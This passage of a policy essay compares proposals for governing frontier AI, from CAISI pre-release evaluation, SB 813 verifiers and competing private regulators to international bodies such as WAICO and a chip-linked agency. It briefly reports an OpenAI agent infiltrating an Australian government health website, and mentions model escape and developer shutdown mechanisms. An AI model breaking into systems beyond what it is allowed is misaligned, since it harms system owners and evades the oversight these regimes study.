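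OpenAI's blueprint would give CAISI authority to evaluate models but not to block their release. Once CAISI had enough staff, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before release. CAISI would recommend safeguards. The developer would then decide whether to release the model, and would publish the findings and explain its response. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

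The case for this arrangement is that no single official could keep a useful product from the public, which Khan accepts as a legitimate aim. Developers would also remain liable for severe harm. But neither publicity nor a lawsuit can undo a catastrophe, and the deadline makes the rule weakest when CAISI is busiest. A draft House bill implies funding of about $100 million a year, which would have to cover secure computing for classified work and specialists whom the labs can easily pay more. Khan suggests that a missed deadline could instead trigger a short extension. Developers would then no longer benefit from an overloaded evaluator, though some models that turn out to be safe would be delayed.

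### Australia's regulator and the European code

Australia's government announced on 10 November 2026 that it would legislate for a new regulator of frontier AI companies. On the same day it published the recommendations of a review into how an OpenAI agent had infiltrated a government health website. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), companies would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks and respond to updated standards. The regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the existing Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise.

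None of the six duties requires a company to get approval before release. The government has not yet published a draft bill, a start date, the size of the penalties or a definition of a frontier company, so it is too early to judge how strict the regime will be. Much of its influence over developers will depend on how much they want to sell in Australia.

The European Union already has a binding law, the AI Act, which it adopted in 2024. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, track incidents and keep the model secure. The Act states these duties in general terms, and a Code of Practice published in 2025 describes how to meet them. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, led the drafting of the code over several months with companies, academics and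 civil society groups, according to Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2023, updated 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were among the first to sign the code.

Signing the Code is voluntary. A company that follows it can use it to show that it complies with the Act, at least until European standards bodies finish more formal technical standards. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show compliance in some other way. Unlike the Dumfries House Principles, the Code is backed by a law that applies whether or not a company signs.

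The Commission enforces the Act's duties rather than the Code itself. It can demand information, evaluate a model and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is not yet clear how readily the Commission will use these substantial powers against a large American company.

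### The aviation comparison after the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software responded to a false reading from a single sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The FAA had certified the aircraft but delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees authorised to act on the agency's behalf. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

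The FAA had the legal power to refuse the certificate and to ground the aircraft, which it eventually did, but it lacked enough independent knowledge of the design to use that power in time. Hadfield and Clark describe its oversight as grossly underfunded and inadequate, and note that government inspectors had repeatedly reported the problem before the crashes.

An AI agency would face more pressure to delegate than the FAA did, because much of the expertise is in the labs. Khan points out that under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would develop its test methods with the companies and rely partly on measurements from them. A public agency might then endorse tests that the industry had largely designed. Khan would let companies contribute but leave final authorship to the agency, with published methods and independent validation.

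Boeing's own employees certified its aircraft. Amodei's private evaluators would be an improvement because they would not work for the developer. But some of the conflict of interest returns if the developer chooses and pays the evaluator, particularly when the agency has too few experts to notice a poor review.

The science of AI testing is immature, which is as much a problem for the comparison with aviation as for the one with brokers. Aviation regulators can draw on decades of accident investigations, but an AI agency would have to develop its tests while using them to make decisions. Amodei himself treats the aviation comparison as temporary because he thinks the most powerful systems may come to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft.

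Still, the crashes are a stronger argument against careless delegation than against agencies. Commercial flying became very safe under public regulators that could ground aircraft. An AI agency would need to do enough of the testing itself to know when someone else's test is wrong.

### Gadinis's objection, and who can compel

Even a well-staffed agency could lack independence from the president. In September 2026, President Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Berkeley law professor Gadinis (2026) treats the post as a warning, arguing that after a Supreme Court decision in June almost every federal agency answers to the White House, so the president could fire the officials running an AI regulator at will.

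Gadinis would rather build on what the companies already do. They publish safety frameworks, describe their models' failings and let outsiders test some models before release. METR, an independent evaluator, had access to unreleased models at four labs for a month in spring 2026. He argues that the industry still lacks a written standard that every lab must meet and independent auditors who check compliance.

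His model is accounting, where professional bodies founded an international standards committee in 1973. The committee operated as a club for about 25 years, until the SEC refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 the accountants separated the standards board from the industry that paid for it, and its members gave up their ties to firms. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but the group has no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the standards.

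This history supports Gadinis's view of who should write the rules, but also the reply that only government can compel compliance. The club reformed because a public agency withheld something it wanted, and companies follow the standards because national laws require them to. Without such laws, a similar board for AI would be as easy to ignore as the labs' planned Authority.

Avoiding an agency wouldn't keep the White House out of AI, since the administration blocked Anthropic's models without one. A statute could at least limit the grounds for intervention, require equal treatment of similar models and let developers appeal quickly to a court, as Anthropic suggests. Those limits protect companies from excessive intervention but do little about an official who ignores a dangerous release because its developer is politically favoured. Gadinis's independent board would handle that problem better,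 because its auditors could publish a bad finding whatever the White House wanted.

### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would have government decide what regulation must achieve and leave the methods to competing private regulators. They first proposed these "regulatory markets" in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). They argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed AI rules, and that industry standards bodies lack the democratic authority to decide how much risk the public should bear.

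Hadfield and Clark work through the example of biological weapons:

1. The government sets one date for licensing private testing companies and another by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed company.
2. It appoints an expert group to define the outcome. A licensed regulator's methods must justify high confidence that skilled attackers could not use a model to become significantly better at making listed biological toxins.
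3. Testing companies apply, and the expert group judges whether their methods are good enough. It makes the requirements more specific as the science improves.
4. Each developer chooses a licensed regulator and pays for its services. The regulator tests the model, sets requirements and can impose penalties, using authority from both its contract and the government.
5. The government keeps checking the regulators' results. It can suspend, restrict or revoke the licence of one that falls short.

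A developer must buy oversight from a licensed regulator, but it can switch to a cheaper or faster one. Hadfield and Clark hope this competition will attract investment in better tests, which civil servants have neither the money nor the incentive to invent. An engineer who built safety tools inside a lab could leave to sell them to the whole industry. One regulator could also hold licences in several countries, so a developer might satisfy different national requirements through a single contract.

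The scheme works best where the government can measure the outcome. With self-driving cars, it can count accidents and compare the cars that each regulator oversees. Catastrophic AI risk is much harder to measure. Suppose a strict regulator keeps the chance of a disaster at 0.1 per cent a year and a lax one lets it rise to 1 per cent. Over five years, the strict regulator would have a 99.5 per cent chance of a clean record and the lax one a 95 per cent chance. The government would learn almost nothing by counting disasters, even though the annual risk is ten times as high under the lax regulator.

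The expert group would therefore have to test the regulators' methods directly. It could give each regulator a model with a hidden flaw and see which regulators found it. Hadfield and Clark suggest a similar test for drones, in which the government would attack the systems itself to see whether a regulator's security rules worked. Planting flaws could be quite informative, but the government would need experts who know enough to make them realistic. Hadfield and Clark accept that their scheme would reduce the government's need for technical staff but not remove it.

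They also accept that competition between regulators could fail if only two or three companies build a particular kind of AI. Each regulator needs several customers and reason to fear losing them. With about five frontier developers, three regulators would have fewer than two customers each on average, and losing one might put a regulator out of business. Requiring separate licences for biology, cybersecurity and loss of control wouldn't add customers, though specialists could also serve smaller AI companies and other industries.

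### Ball's voluntary version

The proposal in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) is based on Hadfield and Clark's idea of competing private regulators, but lets developers decide whether to join. A government commission would license private bodies with technical expertise and independence from industry. Each body would publish its own safety and security standards, certify developers that met them, and audit those developers once a year.

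In return, a certified developer would be protected from tort claims, which are lawsuits over injuries and losses, for harm caused by users who misuse its models. If a criminal used a model to defraud someone, the victim couldn't sue the developer in tort. The protection would not cover harm caused by a model that escaped from the developer's own systems, or claims under civil rights and consumer protection statutes. A developer would also lose the protection if it acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.

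Dean Ball defends this bargain by comparing AI to electricity and telephones. A fraud victim can't sue the telephone company, because people can misuse such a general technology in too many ways for its provider to be liable for them all. He also argues that, without a scheme like his, judges and juries with no expertise in AI would write the first serious safety standards one lawsuit at a time.

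The liability shield may be the weakest incentive where safety rules matter most. In the worked example with companies A and B, a company gains 4 by skipping tests when its rival tests, so losing the shield deters it only if the shield is worth more than 4. A developer that expects misuse lawsuits to cost it 3 would do better to stay outside the scheme, or to join and skip the tests. The shield mainly rewards companies for reducing ordinary, frequent harms. Protection from lawsuits over an enormous catastrophe adds little to its value, because no company can lose more than it is worth.

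The shield also weakens the pressure from lawsuits. The public might still gain if the private body's standards were good, but if they were poor, victims of misuse would have given up their claims for little in return. Ball is open to narrower versions, such as ending the shield above $500 million in property damage, or presuming that a certified company took reasonable care unless the victim proves otherwise.

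### California's SB 813 and similar laws

California adopted part of this idea, without the shield, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), which analyses an earlier version of the bill, lists its source as Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his proposal.

California's SB 813 creates a category of "independent verification organisations", auditors that the state recognises as competent to assess the risks of AI systems. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the law's final text. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for choosing these organisations and procedures for suspending or removing them. Grounds for removal include conflicts of interest, false statements, poor cybersecurity and conduct that casts doubt on an organisation's competence. Each year,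 designated organisations must report their methods and any relevant changes in their funding to the agency and the legislature.

No developer has to hire a state-approved verifier. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court may consider an audit, but the audit doesn't settle the case. A developer who hires a verifier therefore mainly gains a more credible claim to have been careful. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, but it may be at least a year before a set of approved verifiers is working.

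An earlier version of the law would have created an AI standards commission, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The commission would have written minimum standards based on existing California law and advanced standards based on the best emerging practice. The final law has no commission, and each organisation proposes its own benchmarks and methods when it applies. California will thus check the verifiers' credentials more directly than the safety of any model.

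Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. It sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. Virginia has been more cautious. Its HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study whether a framework for independent verification organisations would work, according to PolicyRisk. The governor approved the bill in April 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026). Illinois has gone further than both states by requiring annual audits from 2028.

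### Whether competing regulators would become lenient

A developer that can choose its regulator has a reason to choose a lenient one. Something similar happened before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the mortgage investments they were selling, and the agencies gave high ratings to bad ones. Hadfield and Clark add that the agencies had no formal government oversight and that the law shielded them from liability for their errors.

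Suppose a private regulator can attract extra customers worth 2 a year by being lenient with them, but would lose 20 in future profits if the government took away its licence. Leniency is profitable unless the chance of losing the licence exceeds 10 per cent a year. If the government notices leniency only after a disaster, and the chance of a disaster under a lenient regulator is 1 per cent a year, the expected loss is 0.2 a year, a tenth of what is needed to deter leniency.

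Hadfield and Clark rely mainly on that threat. They think rival regulators would help by reporting cheats, and they would consider limiting market share so that no regulator became indispensable. Rivals might notice an implausibly quick review, but they wouldn't normally see the confidential test results, and three or four regulators could also collude.

Under Ball's proposal, if the commission revoked a private body's licence for negligence, every company that body had certified would lose its liability shield, including those that had done nothing wrong. A careful company would then have a reason to avoid a regulator with careless clients. But if all the major developers chose the same lenient body, revoking its licence would expose the entire industry to lawsuits at once, so the commission might well ignore its negligence.

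Other safeguards concern how verifiers are paid. Under ARI's proposal, developers would pay fees into a fund that the regulator administers, and the share of a verifier's revenue that could come from any one developer would be capped. The cap would have to be fairly loose at first, because a verifier with five clients that pay equal amounts gets 20 per cent of its revenue from each. SB 813 lets the audited company pay its auditor directly, at market rates, but forbids payments that depend on the result. An auditor that wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient.

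Taking away the developer's choice seems more promising. Anthropic suggests that government could rate evaluators on the rigour of their reasoning and assign highly rated ones at random, particularly when the stakes are high. In the last phase of ARI's plan, two verifiers would examine each developer in each area of risk, one chosen by the developer and the other by the government. A marked difference between their findings would prompt an investigation, so a lenient verifier would risk exposure at every examination instead of only after a disaster. In the calculation above, a one in five chance of losing the licence each year would mean an expected loss of 4 for the verifier, twice what it gained by being lenient.

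### Whether government would end up repeating the auditors' work

Thomas objects to licensed private auditors because government would have to repeat their work. To know that an auditor had tested a model properly, officials would need to understand the model and run many of the same tests. Private auditors would then add little except delay, while the public paid for expertise in government and developers paid for it again in fees.

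The usual answer to the charge of complete duplication is that government can check a sample. ARI would have federal examiners permanently carry out some of the examinations in every area of risk, which would keep their skills current and give them results to compare with the private verifiers'. With five developers and ARI's five areas of risk, there would be 25 combinations to examine. If officials examined five, they would repeat a fifth of the work, and a verifier that couldn't predict which five would have to take care over all 25. Sampling is a good answer to the charge, but it doesn't reduce the range of skills government needs, because officials who examine even one model for biological risk must know how to do it.

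Sampling saves the most effort when there are many companies to examine. Hadfield and Clark imagine a government overseeing five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies. But Khan counts roughly five labs at the frontier, and argues that government assessors could be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent than a new industry of certified private assessors. Private firms might still recruit good people faster because they can pay more, but an agency could hire those firms as contractors without letting developers choose them.

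On present numbers, Thomas's objection is strong against licensing private regulators immediately and weaker against adding them later. Under ARI's proposal, government would conduct every examination at first, and an accredited private verifier would join it in a given area only after a named official certified that there were enough competent verifiers. ARI expects private verifiers to become necessary as developers release more models and use more of them internally. If the number of frontier developers stays near five and government can hire enough examiners, it may never need private verifiers.

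## Holding rules in common between countries

A government with enough examiners could test every model developed on its territory, but its citizens would still be exposed to models from other countries. Hassabis hopes that an American body could lead to world standards, but the sanction in his plan is exclusion from the US market. TechCentral notes that he doesn't explain how such a body would make Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu AI submit their models. A sales ban would also have little effect on those Chinese developers that give away open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and run the model themselves.

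A national regulator also has no access to foreign models that aren't sold, such as those used only inside a company's laboratories or run on an army's classified computers. Governments tend to exempt their own armed forces too. The EU's AI Act, for example, doesn't apply to military uses. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the government to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how it uses their products (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

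Other governments would have little reason to trust a national regulator's results. If CAISI, the US testing office, declared an American model safe, Chinese officials could suspect that it had been lenient with a national champion, and US officials would probably view a Chinese certificate the same way. In the worked example, companies A and B could keep testing without a penalty as long as each could see that the other was doing so. Two countries can't do the same if they can't see into each other's laboratories.

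### Altman's forum

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed in the Financial Times on 1 July 2026 that the United States lead an international forum of government representatives, independent technical experts and others. The forum would set standards, analyse the abilities and risks of models, and make the technology "available to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). His precedents include aviation safety rules, international financial standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* adds that the forum would certify countries as well as companies, and would use access to frontier models and markets as leverage.

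That reward is worth only as much as the gap between American models and what a country can get elsewhere. Suppose the best American models are worth 10 a year to a country, a free Chinese model is worth 8, and following the forum's rules reduces the value of joining by 3. Joining leaves the country with 7, so it does better with the free model. If the free model were worth only 5, the country would do better by joining. The forum would therefore lose much of its influence if open-weight models stayed close to the frontier.

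The United States would also have to supply the access reliably. A June export order led to the shutdown of Fable 5. TechCentral reports that the R Street Institute, an American think tank, then warned that such orders had become "a standing policy tool". A country that had rewritten its laws to join the forum could lose its access for reasons unrelated to safety. CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* suggests that these reversals might make China look like the steadier partner.

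A US-led forum would have another credibility problem because the US doesn't bind its own developers. Trump's executive order of 2 June asks them to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access before release, and it rules out compulsory licensing. Other countries might well ask why their companies should obey standards that American ones can decline. TechCentral reports that Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, argues that international bodies on banking and money laundering worked because non-compliance carried real penalties.

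It is unclear whether Altman's forum would include China. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that in May OpenAI had supported a US-led body that would include China. China would want something in return for accepting American leadership, but the proposal offers little beyond models its own developers are trying to match.

### Belfield's agency and chip agreement

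In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Cambridge researcher Belfield (2024) proposes offering access to specialised chips, which are scarcer than finished models. Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of these chips, and many steps in their supply chain depend on only one to three companies, whereas each of the nuclear-related goods that exporting countries control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Governments may be able to stop shipments of chips even if they can't stop model files from crossing a border.

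Under Haydn Belfield's design, each country would first regulate its own developers. A company planning a training run above a threshold, at present about 10²⁶ operations, would notify its government and might eventually need approval. An International AI Agency would then write common standards, monitor whether countries and companies followed them, and help spread the benefits of AI, for example by building skills and computing capacity in countries that lack them. A Secure Chips Agreement would give countries an incentive to take part, because those whose regulation the agency had not certified could not import the most advanced chips.

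Belfield expects this to take years or decades. The agency would grow out of joint testing by national AI safety institutes. Governments would agree on common standards at summits, and monitoring would start with simple checks, such as whether companies had published the documents they promised. Audits of data centres would come last. The chip agreement would begin with a registry that gave each advanced chip its own identity number. Records of who held each chip and random audits would follow.

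Some of these systems may be developed for commercial reasons. Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, had 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit. Tanner and colleagues report that the State Department plans to fund a platform that would record the origin of chips and minerals to speed up their shipment, starting with Panama's ports. A chip registry would need similar records. But Pax Silica aims to secure supply, and its declaration is not binding, so its members would still have to agree to make chip sales conditional on safety.

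Belfield admits that the design becomes much less attractive if training methods improve a lot or if developers can spread a training run over many sites. If the computing needed for a given level of ability halved each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ three years later. It would be just as dangerous but well below the threshold, so the agency would have to keep lowering its threshold and watching more companies.

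The chip reward would work best on countries that can't make advanced chips but can still buy them. China makes some of its own, and US export controls already restrict what it can import, so threatening to withhold the restricted chips would achieve little. Lifting those controls could give China a strong reason to join, but the US would have to give up a policy it regards as a strategic advantage.

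### What carries over from nuclear inspection

The IAEA, on which Belfield models his agency, separates the people who establish the facts from those who decide what to do about them. A country without nuclear weapons declares what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors compare the declaration with their own measurements, and use seals, cameras and samples to look for anything missing or hidden. The agency's director general reports the findings to a board of 35 governments, which decides whether the country has broken its obligations. If it has, the board reports the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions that every UN member must apply.

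The board found Iran in breach in September 2005, three years after the country's secret sites became public, and the Security Council imposed sanctions in December 2006. The board referred North Korea to the Council in 1993. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits most countries not to acquire nuclear weapons, in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors can report a breach, but governments then have to agree on a response.

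This division of labour would suit AI. Technical staff who found that a developer had skipped a test wouldn't also have to decide whether to start a diplomatic crisis, so they would have less reason to soften their report. The IAEA's practice of combining inspections with help in using nuclear energy peacefully would also carry over. That help gives countries with no interest in weapons a reason to belong. Belfield counts 178 members.

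The IAEA's method of measuring nuclear material is much harder to apply to AI. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so if a country declares 100 kilograms and inspectors can find only 92, they know that about a bomb's worth is missing. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so inspectors have no missing quantity to find.

Belfield replies that training is physical even if the model isn't. He estimates that by 2030 a frontier training run could need five gigawatts of power, as much as the largest nuclear plants produce. A site of that size would be hard to hide. But counting its chips shows only how much computing power a country has, because the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for customers. Even if inspectors confirmed a training run, they would still have to judge whether the resulting model was dangerous, and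 the tests for that are still poor.

Critics also object that governments agreed on the nuclear danger when they founded the IAEA in 1957 but don't agree on the danger from AI. Belfield thinks testing will produce the evidence to settle that disagreement. This may be too hopeful, given how ambiguous Anthropic's biological trials were. But governments could agree to share tests before they agreed on what the results meant.

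The treaty's central bargain would suit AI even less. The treaty allowed five countries to keep nuclear weapons, and inspectors have only limited access to those countries' sites. Tanner and colleagues cite a UN scientific panel's finding that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. Exempting these two countries would therefore leave about nine tenths of that computing power outside the system. Both also have a veto in the Security Council, so an AI agency would need some penalties that don't require a vote there, which could include suspending chip exports.

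### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

While American executives were proposing forums, China founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body with headquarters in Shanghai. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement establishing it, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 37 members, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil, Ethiopia and Serbia. The list does not include the United States or any EU member state. By November, the Chinese government counted 38 founding members and China's legislature had ratified the agreement, according to Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

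A Council makes WAICO's decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can admit observers and set up subsidiary bodies and working groups. WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance in August, and SESEC's summary of the agreement gives no voting rule. If each member has one vote and a majority decides, developing countries could outvote China. If the Council needs consensus, any member, including China, could block a safety rule it disliked.

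So far WAICO appears to have no power to make binding safety rules. Its agreement aims for AI that is beneficial, safe and fair, but SESEC lists its working priorities as building members' AI capacity, matching suppliers with users, and supporting the UN. None of these requires developers to pass a test. CEIAS observes that WAICO treats safety and governance largely as spreading AI capabilities to states that lack them.

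This idea of safety differs from the one behind the American proposals, but there is demand for it. In consultations before a UN meeting on AI in July, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A country with no AI industry may reasonably worry more about depending on a foreign supplier than about a weapon that nobody has built yet. KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, as saying at WAICO's launch that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". A safety body that gave these countries duties but no benefits would probably struggle to recruit them.

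WAICO could take up safety later through its working groups. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO's members will have a real say or will simply adopt Chinese-led standards.

### What other governments have agreed to do

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a joint statement on frontier AI. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the number of countries had reached 21 a day later. The leaders asked companies to adopt mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards,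 enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement creates no agency, sets no thresholds and binds nobody. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. Governments have been slow to agree on thresholds. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 governments and the EU promised to identify shared thresholds, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, and hoped to have proposals ready by the next summit, in France. More than two years later, the September signatories wanted an institution that would act on thresholds but did not suggest any.

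Support for a new institution may also be shallow. Earlier in September, all the G20 countries backed an American position that favours existing regulators over new AI watchdogs, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). Australia, Canada and Germany, all G20 members, also signed the later statement. The two positions are compatible only because the statement asks governments to "explore" an institution, not to create one.

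Britain and France joined seven other governments and nine companies in a declaration in Paris on 9 November. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, but not Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories will develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format. The developers also promised mechanisms to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use, two stages that rules on market access don't cover. National authorities would oversee compliance, so the declaration adds no international enforcer.

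National AI safety institutes, government bodies that test models and study their risks, do much of the practical work. Their network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, runs joint tests and compares methods. In 2025, for example, its members tested whether AI agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud. The Paris signatories want the network to make test results easier to compare and available to more countries.

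The network can't order a developer to do anything, so its influence depends on what each government does with the results. Belfield points out that if the institutes agreed on the best way to run a test, and each country then wrote that method into its own rules, they would create an international standard without founding a new organisation. This process is slow, but it doesn't require the United States and China to agree on who leads.

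### One central body or several

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp draw on the history of other international regimes to argue that a central organisation can have more political power and save governments from having to join many overlapping ones. They also warn that it can be slow and brittle, and may have to weaken its rules to attract members. The World Trade Organization, for example, has great authority over trade, but its members, who decide by consensus, never completed the broad round of negotiations they began in 2001.

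*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) rates three possible memberships for a group that writes AI safety standards.

| Membership | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | A standard it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, who include the US, the EU and Japan | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds |
| The US and China, perhaps with the other Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
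| A broad range of countries | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting models |

These ratings are judgements, but the trade-off is real. The broad group would resemble the main international committee on AI standards, where national delegations have equal votes and standards typically go five years between revisions. The proposal is to run all three groups at once, with the safety institutes keeping the groups' work consistent. That seems sensible for test methods, which a small expert group can write quickly and others can copy. It is less convincing for safety thresholds, because the Chinese government has little reason to hold its developers to a limit it had no part in setting.

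Having several bodies also lets governments choose the one that requires the least of them. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa all signed the September statement and belong to WAICO, and Kazakhstan also belongs to Pax Silica. These overlaps are not improper, and at present the commitments hardly conflict. But if one body began to require expensive tests, a government could say that it preferred to meet its responsibilities through another.

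Cihon, Maas and Kemp note that this kind of forum shopping can also be beneficial. In the 1990s, governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel landmines gave up on slow UN negotiations and wrote a stricter treaty of their own, although the United States, Russia and China stayed out. A group of willing countries could similarly adopt strict AI tests without waiting for everyone. But a landmine treaty protects people wherever a government stops laying mines, while a dangerous AI model from one country that stays out can reach all the others.

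A strict body could discourage shopping for a more lenient one by offering something other bodies can't, such as chips, and by accepting another body's test results only if they met its own minimum. Cihon, Maas and Kemp warn that locking in a badly designed central institution could be worse than fragmentation. A single world regulator looks premature, since neither the United States nor China has backed even the September statement. A narrow agreement between the two countries to warn each other about serious incidents seems more achievable. On 20 September, senior officials from both countries pledged further talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

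### A Chinese model that a US-led body would have refused

Suppose a US-led body refuses to approve any model that would help a novice make a biological weapon, and a Chinese developer outside the body then publishes the weights of a model it would have refused. Within days, people in many countries have copied the weights, some have removed the model's safeguards, and no international body can get the copies back. The developer may not think it has been reckless. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, argues that security comes from broad access and not from technological barriers, according to TechCentral.

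Altman's forum could refuse to certify the model, and its members could forbid companies to host it or build it into products. Hugging Face, a large distributor of open-weight models that signed the Paris Declaration, would be an obvious place to start. These steps would reduce casual use, but a determined attacker would find another copy. The forum could also cut the developer off from American models, which would matter little to a company that already has a strong one. If China were a member, the forum could ask Beijing to hold back the developer's next release. That would be far more useful, because the Chinese government has legal power over the company, which the forum lacks.

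Belfield's agency would have had its best chance to act before the release. If China had joined, the developer would have notified its government before training began, and the agency could have pressed for tests while the weights were still on the company's servers. After the release, the agency could withdraw its certification of China's regulatory system, and the other members could stop chip exports until China corrected the fault, which might prevent another such release. If China had never joined, the members would already be withholding their chips and would have little else to threaten. China would veto an appeal to the Security Council.

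WAICO's Council could set up a working group on the model, but some members might welcome the release. One of WAICO's priorities is to encourage countries to build open-source AI together, and governments without frontier developers would have gained a powerful model for free. But many of them would be poorly prepared for a biological attack. If they came to see the model as a threat, China might take their complaints more seriously than those of the United States, because China founded WAICO partly to win their support.

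The safety institutes could probably act first, because they don't need the developer's permission to test a model that is free to download. Several institutes could run the same biological tests, measure how much more help the model gives than older ones, and warn governments and the companies that make DNA to order. If a Chinese laboratory took part, Beijing would find the results harder to dismiss. If the UN institution described in the September statement existed, and governments had agreed on the threshold, it could call them together to discuss the results.

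The release would also put pressure on the US-led body to relax its own rule. Its members would lose customers to a free competitor, like the company that earns 4 by testing while its rival skips. They could argue, with some justification, that withholding a similar model adds little safety once one is on the internet. But that argument depends on how similar the models are, and the companies making it would want to release their own. The body could judge this better if it had decided beforehand how close the two models' test results must be and who would run the comparison.

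## Legal powers that survive lawsuits and changes of government

If the American members of a rule-keeping body agreed to hold back a model when a similar one from China was already free to download, their own customers could sue them for it. US law is the main concern for anyone founding such a body, because most frontier developers are American. A founder has to know whether rivals may legally make such an agreement, whether a private body may enforce it, how much control the president would have over that body, and how easily a later government could abolish it.

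### When competitors may agree on safety

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits companies from making agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. A few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, are illegal per se, which means that courts won't consider any justification for them.

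Much safety work should pass the rule of reason. Current and former antitrust officials seem to accept that competitors may test models together and warn one another about attacks, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. The article treats talks about release dates, training budgets and the pace of innovation as closer to an antitrust violation. A rule requiring every developer to run certain biology tests leaves each company free to decide when to start testing and when to launch, while a promise that nobody will launch before March makes launch timing a joint decision. A compulsory 30-day review falls between the two because every member accepts a delay but still picks its own launch date.

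*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examines the riskiest case, using a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett designed. Under this scheme, evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the other developers, who stop work on similar models. They all resume once the developer has dealt with the danger and the model meets a set safety threshold.

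The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves. If each decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure, there is no agreement and little to sue over. Separate contracts with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, are easier to defend than a direct pact, but one company's failed test still stops another company's product. A formal agreement among the companies to pause could be illegal per se.

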